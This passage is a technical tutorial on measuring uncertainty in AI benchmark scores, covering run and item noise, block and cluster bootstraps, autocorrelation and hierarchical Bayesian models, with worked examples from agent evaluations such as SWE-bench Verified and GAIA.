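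More item noise remains in a comparison when the systems differ more. The agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, with at least five tries at each. An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, treated the tasks as a sample and clustered the results by task. Of the 25 gaps between agents with adjacent ranks, 24 were too small to distinguish from noise. This is partly because many agents had similar scores, with ranks 5 to 13 all between 62% and 67%.

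### Temperature zero doesn't remove the noise

Miller advises against removing run noise by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable next token. Suppose a model's pass rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always answers a question correctly if its original pass rate was above one half, and incorrectly otherwise. Run noise disappears, but the item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is exactly as noisy as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer helps. The average score can also change. For example, it rises from 67% to 75% if the original pass rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

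Wang observed a similar tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning. Run noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but total noise hardly changed.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make an agent's runs identical. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds (the software through which a model uses tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in all. Scores still varied at temperature zero, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can change which token has the highest probability. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero lowered the average score on one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4% without reducing the variation between runs.

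### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

Across the 12 combinations, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Two runs of the same agent would therefore often differ by 2 points, about the size of many reported improvements.

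Runs of the same task diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, the median first difference came at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through the run. At temperature zero, it came at the 56th. Another model, run twice at temperature zero on a task in the Django repository, produced the same 93 tokens before writing "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. The first run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

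Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed. They also recommend using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the probability that all k succeed. DeepSWE-preview, on its own training scaffold, had an average score of 34.4%. Its chance of at least one success in five attempts was 52.9%, and its chance of five successes was 15.5%.

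They calculate that, at the median level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers are right for a claim about the same 500 tasks, but they leave out item noise. DeepSWE-preview's score of 34.4% had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The naive formula, which includes both kinds of noise, gives 2.1 points, so each kind accounts for about half the variance. Suppose a second agent has equally noisy results and the correlation between the two agents' true pass rates on the tasks is 0.8. With nine runs each, the probability of detecting a real 2-point improvement on tasks of this kind is about 39%, and even unlimited runs would raise it only to 56%. The probability may be lower still if the repositories also count as a sample.

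### The same agent three days apart

Another way to measure run noise is to run the same agent twice and compare the results. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with a memory system for agents in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*. They ran one version of the system twice, three days apart, on the same tasks from τ²-Retail, a set of customer service tasks for an online shop. The difference in success was 0.00 points, with a 95% interval from −6.98 to +7.27.

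The interval comes from resampling tasks rather than individual attempts, because attempts at the same task share its goal, tools and environment. Its ends are exact multiples of 1/344, which is consistent with a test set of 86 tasks with four attempts at each. Since the two versions are identical, the true difference on every task should be zero. The width of the interval therefore comes entirely from run noise, and an improvement of a few points could not be significant in a test this noisy.

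The interval is surprisingly wide. If attempts were independent, the expected width would be at most ±7.5 points, and only an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would reach that. At an 80% success rate, the maximum would be about ±6.0 points. So either this version of the agent had close to a 50% chance of success on most tasks, or attempts at the same task on the same day tended to succeed or fail together.

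Yu and colleagues treat differences of a few points on τ²-Retail as noise even when the interval excludes zero. The interval already accounts for independent run noise, because each task's average includes that noise. It doesn't account for changes that affect every task on one day, such as an unannounced update to a model behind the service. The difference between the two days compared was zero, which gives no sign of such a change, but two days are too few to rule one out.

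### A coverage test with four levels

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* tested which levels a bootstrap needs to resample. Its simulated benchmark had 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 runs per configuration, for 9,720 results. The score was the average over apps. The apps stayed fixed because the benchmark's designers had chosen them. The study simulated 200 such evaluations and built each interval from 500 resampled datasets.

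| Levels resampled | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Configurations and runs | 56% |
| Scenarios, configurations and runs | 95% |

The simulation used variances estimated from real DigiWorld results. Success rates for the apps ranged from 16% to 62%. Within an app, the standard deviation was about 25 points between scenarios but only about 5 points between configurations of one scenario. With only 120 scenarios, the differences between them contribute 2.3 points to the standard error of the score, while run noise contributes about 0.4 points. An interval based on runs is therefore far too narrow for any claim about new scenarios, whatever the details of the simulation.

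The step from 17% to 56% is harder to interpret. If scores are roughly normal, it implies that resampling configurations made the interval about 3.6 times as wide. Real differences between configurations contribute at most 0.3 points to the standard error, which is too little to explain this. Most of the extra width is probably run noise counted several times, because the method resamples each feature of the configuration separately, as a pigeonhole bootstrap would, and then resamples the runs.

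The simulation favours the full method in one respect, because large differences between scenarios hide the double counting. A second simulation in the paper's appendix used 10 scenarios per app and a standard deviation between scenarios of only 8 points. There, the full method's intervals were 6.5 points wide and contained the true score every time. Resampling runs alone gave intervals 1.3 points wide with 60% coverage, which implies that a width of about 3 points would have been enough.

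The main test also left out the simplest alternative, resampling whole scenarios and keeping all their results. By the variance formulas, the resulting intervals would have covered the true score about 93% of the time, and a small-sample correction for the eight scenarios per app would have removed most of the shortfall from the nominal rate. As in Anglin's simulations of texts nested in people, double counting seems to have made up for a missing small-sample correction.

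The study's coverage figures for single configurations with three runs (25% for the Wald interval and about 95% for the Wilson interval) also depend on how the simulation set the true rates. In the real data, the agents' observed success rate was 0% on about 68% of configurations and 100% on about 32%. The simulation used less extreme true rates. For example, for a configuration with no successes in three runs, it drew a true rate from a distribution with a mean of 12.5%. Three new runs then all fail 72% of the time, which gives a Wald interval of zero width that misses the true rate.

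That assumption doesn't fit the data well. It implies that about a quarter of configurations should have one or two successes in three runs, but hardly any did. The paper's totals (7,740 runs per model and about 19,500 configurations over three models) suggest that most configurations had only one run. A configuration with one run can only have an observed rate of 0% or 100%. If the true rates are close to 0 or 1, the Wald interval isn't nearly as bad as the 25% figure suggests. The Wilson interval is still the safer choice because it works in either case.

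### Which level to resample

Milletarì and Kundu point out that the split into item noise and run noise applies again at each higher level. For A apps, S scenarios per app, C configurations per scenario and K runs per configuration, this gives

Var(s̄) = V_app/A + V_scenario/(AS) + V_config/(ASC) + V_run/(ASCK)

If a level is fixed under the claim being made, that level and every level above it drop out of the sum. The table applies the formula to the calibrated simulation, assuming the apps' success rates are spread evenly between 16% and 62%.

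| Claim about the agent's performance on | What to resample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These exact configurations | Runs within each configuration | 0.4 points |
| These scenarios in new configurations | Configurations within each scenario | 0.4 points |
| New scenarios in these apps | Scenarios within each app | 2.3 points |
| New apps | Whole apps | 4.3 points |

In each row, the results below the resampled level stay together, because resampling them too would count their noise twice. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, does resample several levels at once when estimating how long a task AI agents can complete. For the first row, the variance formula is better than a bootstrap if there are only a few runs per configuration.

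Increasing K shrinks only the last term of the formula. With unlimited runs, the standard error would still be 2.3 points for new scenarios and 4.3 points for new apps. Wang notes that the same limit applies to training curves, which show a model's score on one benchmark at successive points in training. Two curves may stay clearly apart throughout, but every point uses the same questions, so the graph can't show whether the gap would hold on other questions.

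Fixed starting conditions can hide an even larger problem, which is that an agent may fail when those conditions change. The computer-use study recorded the actions of successful runs and wrote a script that repeated them without using any information from the screen. On OSWorld, where each task always begins in the same state, the script scored 71.1%, slightly above the 70.6% of the model it copied. On DigiWorld, where the configuration changes, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. Repeating the OSWorld evaluation a hundred times would have given a very precise estimate of the script's score without revealing that it usually fails when the configuration changes.

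The computers that run the evaluation can also shift every score together. An agent that runs out of time or memory will do so again on the next run with the same limits. To address this, Terminal-Bench's developers ran the version 4.0 tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Version 4.0 also has fewer timeouts and errors, which reduces run noise.

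A claim about a method for building agents adds a level above the agent itself. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studies methods that improve an agent automatically over many rounds. The same method produces a different agent each time, so the study repeats the whole process R times and evaluates each resulting agent M times. The standard error of the method's average score on the test tasks is

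SE = √( (V_build + V_eval/M) / R )

where V_build is the variance between agents from the same method and V_eval is the variance between evaluations of one agent. Testing a single agent more often reduces only V_eval/M. If R is 1, the data contain no information about V_build, just as a benchmark with one repository contains none about how repositories differ.

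## Correlation over time and the block bootstrap

Evaluators often score an agent at every step of a run, for example by checking whether each action was valid. Neighbouring steps tend to have similar results, because an agent that misreads a page keeps acting on the mistake for a while. If an evaluation contains many runs, each run is a cluster. A single long run or a stream of results from a deployed system has no clusters to resample. For such data, the block bootstrap resamples stretches of consecutive results.

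### Autocorrelation

Autocorrelation is the correlation between the values of a series and its own earlier values. The simplest model of it is the first-order autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the previous one:

Xₜ − μ = φ · (Xₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ

Here μ is the long-run mean, eₜ is noise drawn independently at each step, and φ is the correlation between neighbouring values. Values k steps apart have a correlation of φᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

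Steps scored as right or wrong can follow the same pattern. Suppose an agent succeeds 96% of the time after a successful step but only 16% of the time after a failed one. Its long-run success rate is 80%, the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.8, and a run of failures lasts about six steps on average.

To get the variance of the mean, we add the covariances to the naive variance. Each value has one neighbour on either side at every distance, so for a long series

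Var(X̄) ≈ (σ²/n) · (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + 2φ³ + …) = (σ²/n) · (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

At φ = 0.8 the last factor is 1.8/0.2 = 9, so 1,000 steps carry about as much information as 111 independent ones. For the agent above, the naive standard error is 1.3 points and the correct one is 3.8.

| φ | Variance factor | Independent results that 1,000 steps are worth | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
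| −0.2 | 0.67 | 1,500 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 667 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 333 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 111 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 26 | 25% |

Data in time order aren't always strongly correlated. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models on consecutive batches of Wikipedia text, and allowing for autocorrelation widened its intervals by at most 9%.

### Moving blocks and random blocks

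Künsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, introduced the moving block bootstrap, and Liu and Singh developed it further in 1992. For a series of n results and a block length b, the steps are:

1. List every stretch of b consecutive results. The stretches overlap, so there are n − b + 1 of them.
2. Draw n/b stretches at random with replacement, rounding up.
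3. Join them end to end and cut the result to length n.
4. Compute the score of this artificial series.
5. Repeat many times, and take the standard error and percentile interval from the scores as usual.

Each block preserves the correlation among its own results. With b = 1 the method is the ordinary bootstrap, which destroys all of it.

With moving blocks, the first result in the series belongs to only one block, while a result in the middle belongs to b blocks. The documentation of the Python package arch, *Time-series Bootstraps*, advises against moving blocks because they under-sample both ends of the series. The circular version treats the first result as following the last, so every result belongs to b blocks.

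The stationary bootstrap, from Politis and Romano's *The Stationary Bootstrap* (1994), also joins the ends, and makes the block lengths random:

1. Start at a randomly chosen result.
2. With probability 1 − 1/b, continue to the next result in the original series. Otherwise jump to a new randomly chosen result.
3. Repeat step 2 until the artificial series has n results, then compute its score.

The blocks have an average length of b. Because a jump is equally likely everywhere, the artificial series has the same statistical properties at every position, unlike a series with joins at fixed intervals.

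The joins between blocks cause extra trouble for statistics about neighbouring results, such as how often an agent recovers immediately after a failed step. A failure from one part of the run may sit next to a success from another, and the calculation then counts a recovery that never happened. *Bootstraps for Time Series* (Bühlmann, 2002) describes the remedy, which is to turn the series into overlapping pairs of neighbours and then draw blocks of pairs.

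### Choosing the block length

Short blocks lose correlation at the joins. Bühlmann shows that the bootstrap variance of a mean is close to

(1/n) · Σ (1 − |k|/b) · R(k)

where R(k) is the estimated covariance between results k steps apart and the sum runs over distances shorter than b. With blocks of ten, the method therefore drops a tenth of the covariance between neighbours, half of the covariance at distance five, and all of it from distance ten onwards. Long blocks lose less, but few of them fit into the series, so the estimated variance becomes erratic.

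Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, balance the two errors. For a first-order process and blocks of fixed length, their formula reduces to

b = [ 1.5 · n · (2φ/(1 − φ²))² ]^(1/3)

With 1,000 results, this gives blocks of 14 at φ = 0.5 and 31 at φ = 0.8. The best length grows with the cube root of n, so it doubles when n is eight times as large.

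AI evaluations that use block bootstraps don't seem to report coverage, so the table below gives a calculated example for 1,000 normally distributed values with φ = 0.8. The calculation uses approximate formulas for the block bootstrap's bias and variance.

| Block length | Blocks in each artificial series | Typical standard error, as a share of the correct one | Approximate coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
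|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 33% | 49% |
| 5 | 200 | 63% | 78% |
| 10 | 100 | 77% | 87% |
| 31 | 33 | 91% | 92% |
| 100 | 10 | 93% | 91% |
| 200 | 5 | 88% | 88% |

Even the best block length gives slightly less than 95% coverage, but any length from about 20 to 100 gives nearly the same coverage. Coverage falls the most when blocks are much too short.

In practice φ is unknown, and the correlation may not follow a first-order process. Politis and White's automatic procedure plots the estimated autocorrelations, finds the distance beyond which they are all negligible, and uses the covariances out to twice that distance to compute b. Software should include the changes in *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"* (2009), because the original formula for the stationary bootstrap was based on an incorrect variance calculation.

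*Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), which measures how well different methods reconstruct each frame of a video, chose its block lengths from the data. The autocorrelation time, which plays the same role as the variance factor above, was about 6 frames for one video and 47 for another, and the study used blocks of 15 and 50 frames respectively. The 50-frame blocks look too short. If the correlation fades as in a first-order autoregressive process, they would make the standard error of average quality about 23% too small. The shortfall could be smaller for the study's main intervals, which concern differences between methods, because those differences may be less correlated from frame to frame.

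A simple safeguard is to try several block lengths. *Alpha-R1* (2025) tests a language model that selects trading signals, with positions held for five days, and reports intervals for blocks of 5, 10 and 20 days.

### A stable process whose correlation fades

The block bootstrap treats any stretch of the series as a plausible replacement for any other. The series must therefore be stationary, meaning that its average, noise level and correlations stay the same throughout. Correlation must also fade fast enough that distant stretches are almost independent. Künsch proved that, under these conditions, the method gives consistent standard errors if the block length grows with the series but its share of the series shrinks toward zero. Changes in the average distort the standard error of a mean more than changes in the noise level alone.

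Suppose the steps in a 1,000-step run get steadily harder, so that the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 45%, and the steps are otherwise independent. If every such run has the same decline, the overall success rate of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 points. The moving block bootstrap gives about 3.4 points with blocks of 50 steps and about 5.3 with blocks of 200, because some artificial runs contain mostly easy stretches and others mostly hard ones. An interval that keeps widening as the blocks get longer suggests drift or correlation that fades very slowly.

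Neither interval would help predict the agent's next 100 steps, because by the end of the run it succeeds less than half the time. An analyst can handle drift by estimating the trend and drawing blocks from the deviations around it. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) does this in a baseline that it compares with its own, different bootstrap. The method works if the trend is smooth and the deviations are stable. But in a single run, a real decline can look just like a long unlucky spell, and resampling can't separate the two.

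### Many trajectories: resample each one whole

Most agent evaluations don't need blocks, because they contain many separate trajectories (the sequences of steps in individual runs). Resampling whole trajectories as clusters keeps the steps within each one in order. This method doesn't require early and late steps to behave alike, or the correlation between them to fade over time.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, had agents estimate at each step how likely the whole run was to succeed, then compared these forecasts with the outcomes. In 300 runs on multi-step questions, the interval for the calibration error was about ±0.032 when they resampled whole runs and ±0.027 when they resampled individual steps. The difference is modest because the runs averaged only three steps, and Lin and colleagues expect stronger dependence between steps in longer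 runs.

These data violate both assumptions of the block bootstrap. The agent's average forecast was 17 points below the actual success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. Only 15 of the 300 runs reached a sixth step, and 13 of those failed, so late steps come from an unusual set of runs. All the forecasts in a run are also scored against the same final outcome, so the first and last errors stay correlated however many steps separate them.

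In a second experiment, with up to 50 steps per run, Lin and colleagues resampled whole games instead. The agent played each of 134 household games about four times, and a game's difficulty affects every attempt at it.

If an analyst joins the trajectories into one long series and draws blocks from it, some blocks will span more than one trajectory. Suppose there are 100 trajectories of 20 steps each, and any two steps in the same trajectory have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Even if each block is 20 steps long, the same length as a trajectory, nearly all blocks will span two trajectories. The resulting standard error is about 17% too small, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 90% of the time. Resampling whole trajectories avoids this error and requires no block length.

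Whole trajectories are also the right unit to resample when there are few of them, although the interval may be very wide. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect malicious instructions on web pages. The test set had about 200 clean steps and 20 steps with inserted instructions, all from 20 trajectories. They resampled the trajectories 1,000 times to get intervals for AUC, the probability that a random step of one kind scores higher than a random step of the other, where 0.5 is chance. They note that an interval such as 0.327 to 0.647 doesn't show that the classifier is at chance, because it is also consistent with moderate effects.

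Their intervals hold the trained classifier fixed, so they don't include how much the results would vary if it were trained on other trajectories. With only 20 clusters, percentile intervals also tend to be slightly too narrow.

### One long series

When the data contain only one history, the bootstrap needs to resample blocks of time. *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested whether extra reasoning improves language models' stock picks. It collected 808,800 predictions, but each model's predictions on a given day are combined into a single portfolio, so each comparison between reasoning levels uses only 241 daily differences in return. Differences on neighbouring days may be correlated because each position lasts five days.

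Chen and Wang's main intervals use the Newey–West method, which estimates the covariances between nearby days and adds them to the naive variance with declining weights. For GPT-5.6 Luna with company news, the interval for the effect of extra reasoning ran from −5.9 to 4.7 hundredths of a percentage point per day. A bootstrap with moving blocks of five days gave −6.0 to 4.6. This agreement is only weak evidence that either interval is right, because the two methods are nearly the same calculation. With five lags, Newey–West gives the covariance between days k apart a weight of 1 − k/6, and blocks of five days give it 1 − k/5. Their checks with blocks of 10 and 20 days are more informative, and those didn't show a worthwhile benefit from extra reasoning either.

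It is harder to show that an effect is stable over time. For DeepSeek with numerical data, extra reasoning lowered returns by 0.100 points per day in the first half of 2024 and raised them by 0.207 in the second. This difference was not significant after correction for the 18 such tests that Chen and Wang ran. If the difference is real, the interval for 2024 is of little use for predicting the effect in 2025.

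When the series is short, the block bootstrap can narrow the interval and make the evidence look stronger. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) measured the correlation between predicted and actual investment rankings in each of 36 months. The ordinary bootstrap gave an interval of −0.023 to 0.282 for the average correlation. Blocks of three months gave 0.013 to 0.268, and blocks of six gave 0.039 to 0.228, both of which exclude zero.

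Some narrowing of the interval is reasonable because the correlation between neighbouring months was −0.14. A first-order process with that correlation would shrink the interval by about 13%. Using six-month blocks shrank it by 38%, probably because only six blocks fit into each artificial series. The study's caution about whether the average is above zero is sensible.

The duration of the underlying events can also guide the choice of block length. *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026) evaluated an AI weather model every 12 hours for a year and used 14-day blocks, because successive measurements often belong to the same weather system. A year contains about 26 such blocks, regardless of the number of measurements per day.

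Resampling blocks from a single run measures only the noise within that run. In Ding and Do's *ColPackAgent* (2026), an AI agent ran simulations at several pressures to find where a system of hard disks freezes, and used a block bootstrap to calculate the uncertainty. The agent's estimate of the freezing point was about 9.15, but leaving out one of the pressures could move it by about 0.155, far outside the bootstrap interval. Similarly, one long agent run can't show how much a fresh run would differ.

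### Votes and monitoring over time

Human votes on AI answers arrive over months, and many people may vote differently in the same week because of a news story or a change to the website. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked how often voters judged both answers bad when the same two models competed over time. Clustering the votes by model pair gave a standard error of 0.07 for the main trend. Clustering by both pair and week raised it to 0.18. If the larger figure is right, a 95% interval based on the smaller one would cover the true value only about 55% of the time.

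The weeks act as non-overlapping blocks. This is convenient when each week contains many votes, but it assumes that different weeks are independent. If a shock lasts a month, the blocks should be longer.

A company that monitors a deployed system needs to know whether a fall in the system's score is larger than chance would explain. If neighbouring results have a correlation of 0.8 and the test ignores it, a single check on a long window gives a false alarm about 51% of the time instead of 5%. A block bootstrap can largely correct this error rate if the system was stable during the period that defines normal performance.

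Such a period may not exist. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that performance in long dialogues declined from the first turn. In one of its tests, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best detector flagged only 6.7% of the changes.

Block resampling doesn't correct for repeating a test after every new result. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined the common practice of comparing an AI judge with human labels on a rolling window and running a test at the 5% level each time a result arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed, because each repetition is another chance to cross the threshold. Continuous monitoring needs a sequential test, whose error rate stays within its stated limit no matter when the evaluator stops, and that test must also account for any autocorrelation.

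## Hierarchical models that describe the dependence

A hierarchical model explicitly describes how results in a cluster come to resemble each other, which none of the bootstraps so far do. It assumes that each cluster has its own success rate and that these rates come from a common distribution. Fitting the model gives estimates of the overall rate, the spread between clusters and each cluster's own rate. The model can produce usable intervals from very little data, but these intervals depend on assumptions that resampling doesn't need.

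### The beta-binomial model

The simplest version for right-or-wrong results has two steps:

θ_c ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Y_c ~ Binomial(m_c, θ_c)

The first line draws a success rate θ_c for cluster c from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its mean is θ, the overall rate, and d controls how closely the cluster rates are concentrated around θ. The second line draws Y_c, the number of passes among the cluster's m_c items, whose outcomes are independent given θ_c.

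The variance of the cluster rates is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1), so the intraclass correlation is

ρ = 1/(1 + d)

In the earlier example of ten repositories, ρ was 0.125, so d was 7. As d grows, the clusters become more alike and the items become closer to independent, while as d approaches zero, the items in each cluster increasingly pass or fail together.

The parameter θ is an average over clusters, not over items. The earlier system passed 72 of 80 tasks in one repository and 8 of 20 in another, so its item average is 80% and its repository average is 65%. With ρ fixed at 0.125, the model's estimate is about 68%, because it gives the larger repository only slightly more weight. An evaluator who wants the item average has to compute it from the fitted cluster rates and the cluster sizes.

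### Partial pooling

There are two obvious ways to estimate the success rate of one repository. One can use only its own results, which are noisy if it has few tasks, or the overall rate, which ignores real differences. A hierarchical model takes a weighted average of the two, and this is called partial pooling. If θ and d are known, the estimate is

(Y_c + dθ) / (m_c + d)

The repository's own pass rate gets a weight of m_c/(m_c + d). The table uses θ = 60% and d = 7.

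| Passes | Own pass rate | Weight on own pass rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 22% | 69% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 59% | 84% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 59% | 42% |

Two passes out of two are weak evidence, so the estimate stays near 60%, but a hundred out of a hundred would move it close to 100%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends a beta-binomial model for this reason when a benchmark combines a task of about 100 questions with tasks of 5,000 and 10,000.

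### Credible intervals

In practice θ and d are unknown, and most analysts estimate them with Bayesian methods. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknowns before seeing the data, and update it to a posterior, the distribution given the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the model. A 95% confidence interval is instead defined by its coverage, the share of intervals that would contain the true value if the evaluation were repeated many times. The coverage of a credible interval can be far from 95% if the model and prior match reality poorly.

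Bowyer and colleagues give a short procedure for the beta-binomial model:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, with θ uniform between 0 and 1 and d exponential with a mean of 1.
2. For each pair, compute the probability of the observed numbers of passes in all clusters.
3. Redraw from the 10,000 values of θ, with chances proportional to those probabilities.
4. Take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the redrawn values.

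For the earlier reading test, with results of 6/6, 5/5, 3/4, 1/3 and 1/2 on five passages, this model gives a credible interval of about 39% to 90%. The ordinary t interval for the average over passages runs from 35% to 109%. Five passages are too few for either method to give a precise estimate, but the credible interval stays below 100%.

It also avoids the zero-width interval that sign flipping gave when a model failed on none of ten red-team templates. If each template is all-or-nothing, the data amount to ten independent results without a failure, and a uniform prior gives an interval of 0.2% to 28%, which contains that example's true rate of 10%.

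### Random effects on the log-odds scale

The other common version works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value:

log-odds(p_c) = μ + u_c, with u_c ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here μ is the log-odds for a typical cluster, and u_c is a random effect, the amount by which cluster c is easier or harder. This is called a generalized linear mixed model. Its advantage is that it can include other terms on the right-hand side, such as the system tested, the difficulty level, or a second random effect for raters who judged many answers.

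Converting μ back to a percentage gives the pass rate of a typical cluster, not the average pass rate. If the typical cluster has a rate of 80% and σ is 1.5, the average over clusters is about 74%, because rates have more room to fall below 80% than to rise above it. To get the average, the analyst has to average the clusters' pass rates over the distribution of u_c.

### Simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items

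Bowyer and colleagues tested whether such models give valid uncertainty intervals in small evaluations. For each experiment, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. From each rate they generated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 evaluations. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

With independent items, they compared the Wald interval, the percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, the Wilson interval and the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which tends to be too wide. The Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Well over half of that shortfall probably comes from true rates within 3 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where the Wald interval often shrinks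 to zero width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well at every sample size.

In their clustered experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew data from the beta-binomial model and compared normal-approximation, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without an allowance for clusters. Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage across the different evaluation sizes. Intervals based on clustered standard errors and the usual multiplier of 1.96 had too little coverage in small evaluations, as expected with few clusters.

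They found a similar pattern when comparing two systems on the same items and when estimating F1 scores. Each Bayesian calculation took at most about a fifth of a second.

### A test the model could hardly fail

The simulated data came from the same model that the Bayesian method fitted, with the same priors, which guarantees correct coverage. Given any dataset, the true value lies in the 95% credible interval with probability 95%, so coverage averaged over all datasets is also 95%. The clustered experiment is good evidence that the other methods fail, but it couldn't have shown the Bayesian method failing unless there was a programming or sampling error.

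Bowyer and colleagues partly address this by testing true success rates that didn't follow the uniform prior. They drew the rates from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17% in some tests, and fixed them at 50%, 80% or 95% in others. The clustered Bayesian interval stayed close to its nominal coverage in each case. With independent items, the mismatch made Bayesian intervals too wide in the smallest evaluations, but this effect shrank quickly with more data.

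But these tests changed only the overall rate θ. The cluster rates still followed a beta distribution, and d still came from the exponential prior with mean 1. That prior puts the median ρ at 0.59, higher than the values Miller's figures imply for three benchmarks. It gives a ρ below 0.1 a probability of only about 1 in 8,000, yet Qiu found a typical ρ of 0.037 for SWE-bench repositories.

More data can't fully correct this, because the procedure only reweights its initial draws. The largest of 10,000 draws of d is usually about 10, so the fitted ρ can hardly go below 0.09. For many repositories with 20 tasks each and a true ρ of 0.037, this makes the interval more than a quarter too wide. The published procedure suits evaluations with strong clustering, but others need a different prior, and one with a larger mean for d would help.

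The comparison also left out the best alternatives, including the simple t multiplier and Anglin's formula with an adjusted sample size. Both are readily available non-Bayesian methods for small clustered datasets of this kind, but Bowyer and colleagues knew of none. They did try t intervals for comparing two systems with independent items. Coverage improved, but the intervals for the smallest evaluations were more than 100 points wide. Nobody seems to have compared the clustered Bayesian model with all the small-sample corrections on data that don't follow either method's assumptions.

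### HiBayES and the choice of levels

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to evaluations. In its first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly, or 78% of all questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate lies midway between the two domain scores, and Luettgau and colleagues treat the 78% as an overestimate. But neither figure is wrong, since the 78% is an average over questions and the hierarchical model's estimate is an average over domains.

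They also warn that ordinary error bars are much narrower than the model's intervals, but their charts compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which is the confusion Arawjo describes. For coding, the Wald interval is 44% to 50% and the model's is 44% to 49%. For reasoning, both are 83% to 85%. Partial pooling barely changes these domain-level intervals because each domain has thousands of questions.

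A hierarchical model only accounts for dependence at the levels it includes. In their second example, Luettgau and colleagues compare two systems on four benchmarks, with levels for the system, the domain and the benchmark. One of the benchmarks, the reading test RACE-H, has several questions per passage, but the model has no level for passages. Its interval for RACE-H therefore ignores the correlation between questions on the same passage, as the naive interval does. By Miller's figures, it should be about a tenth wider for a claim about new passages.

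Their rule for comparing systems also needs care. If one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's, they conclude that the systems perform equivalently. Suppose system A passes 700 of 1,000 items and system B passes 7 of 10. With uniform priors, A's interval is 67% to 73% and B's is 39% to 89%. The rule would call them equivalent, although B could easily be 15 points better or worse than A. Computing the posterior distribution of the difference is safer. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the same posterior draws also give the probability that A is better than B.

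### Agents that always pass or always fail

The third HiBayES example uses 11,650 results from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. Four models attempted 165 tasks, and two of the models ran at several levels of reasoning effort. The models usually attempted each task ten times in each setting. On most tasks, a model either always passed or always failed.

A plain binomial model fits such data poorly because it predicts too many mixed results. Its predicted success rate depends only on terms for the AI model, task, difficulty and reasoning effort. The beta-binomial version lets the success rate vary further around the value those terms predict, and it fitted clearly better by WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data.

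Luettgau and colleagues also take this comparison as evidence that reasoning effort matters, because the beta-binomial model with reasoning effort fit better than a binomial model without it. But the models also differ in their distribution, so the better fit could come from using the beta-binomial alone. The estimated effects are more direct evidence. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

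### Four times less sensitive

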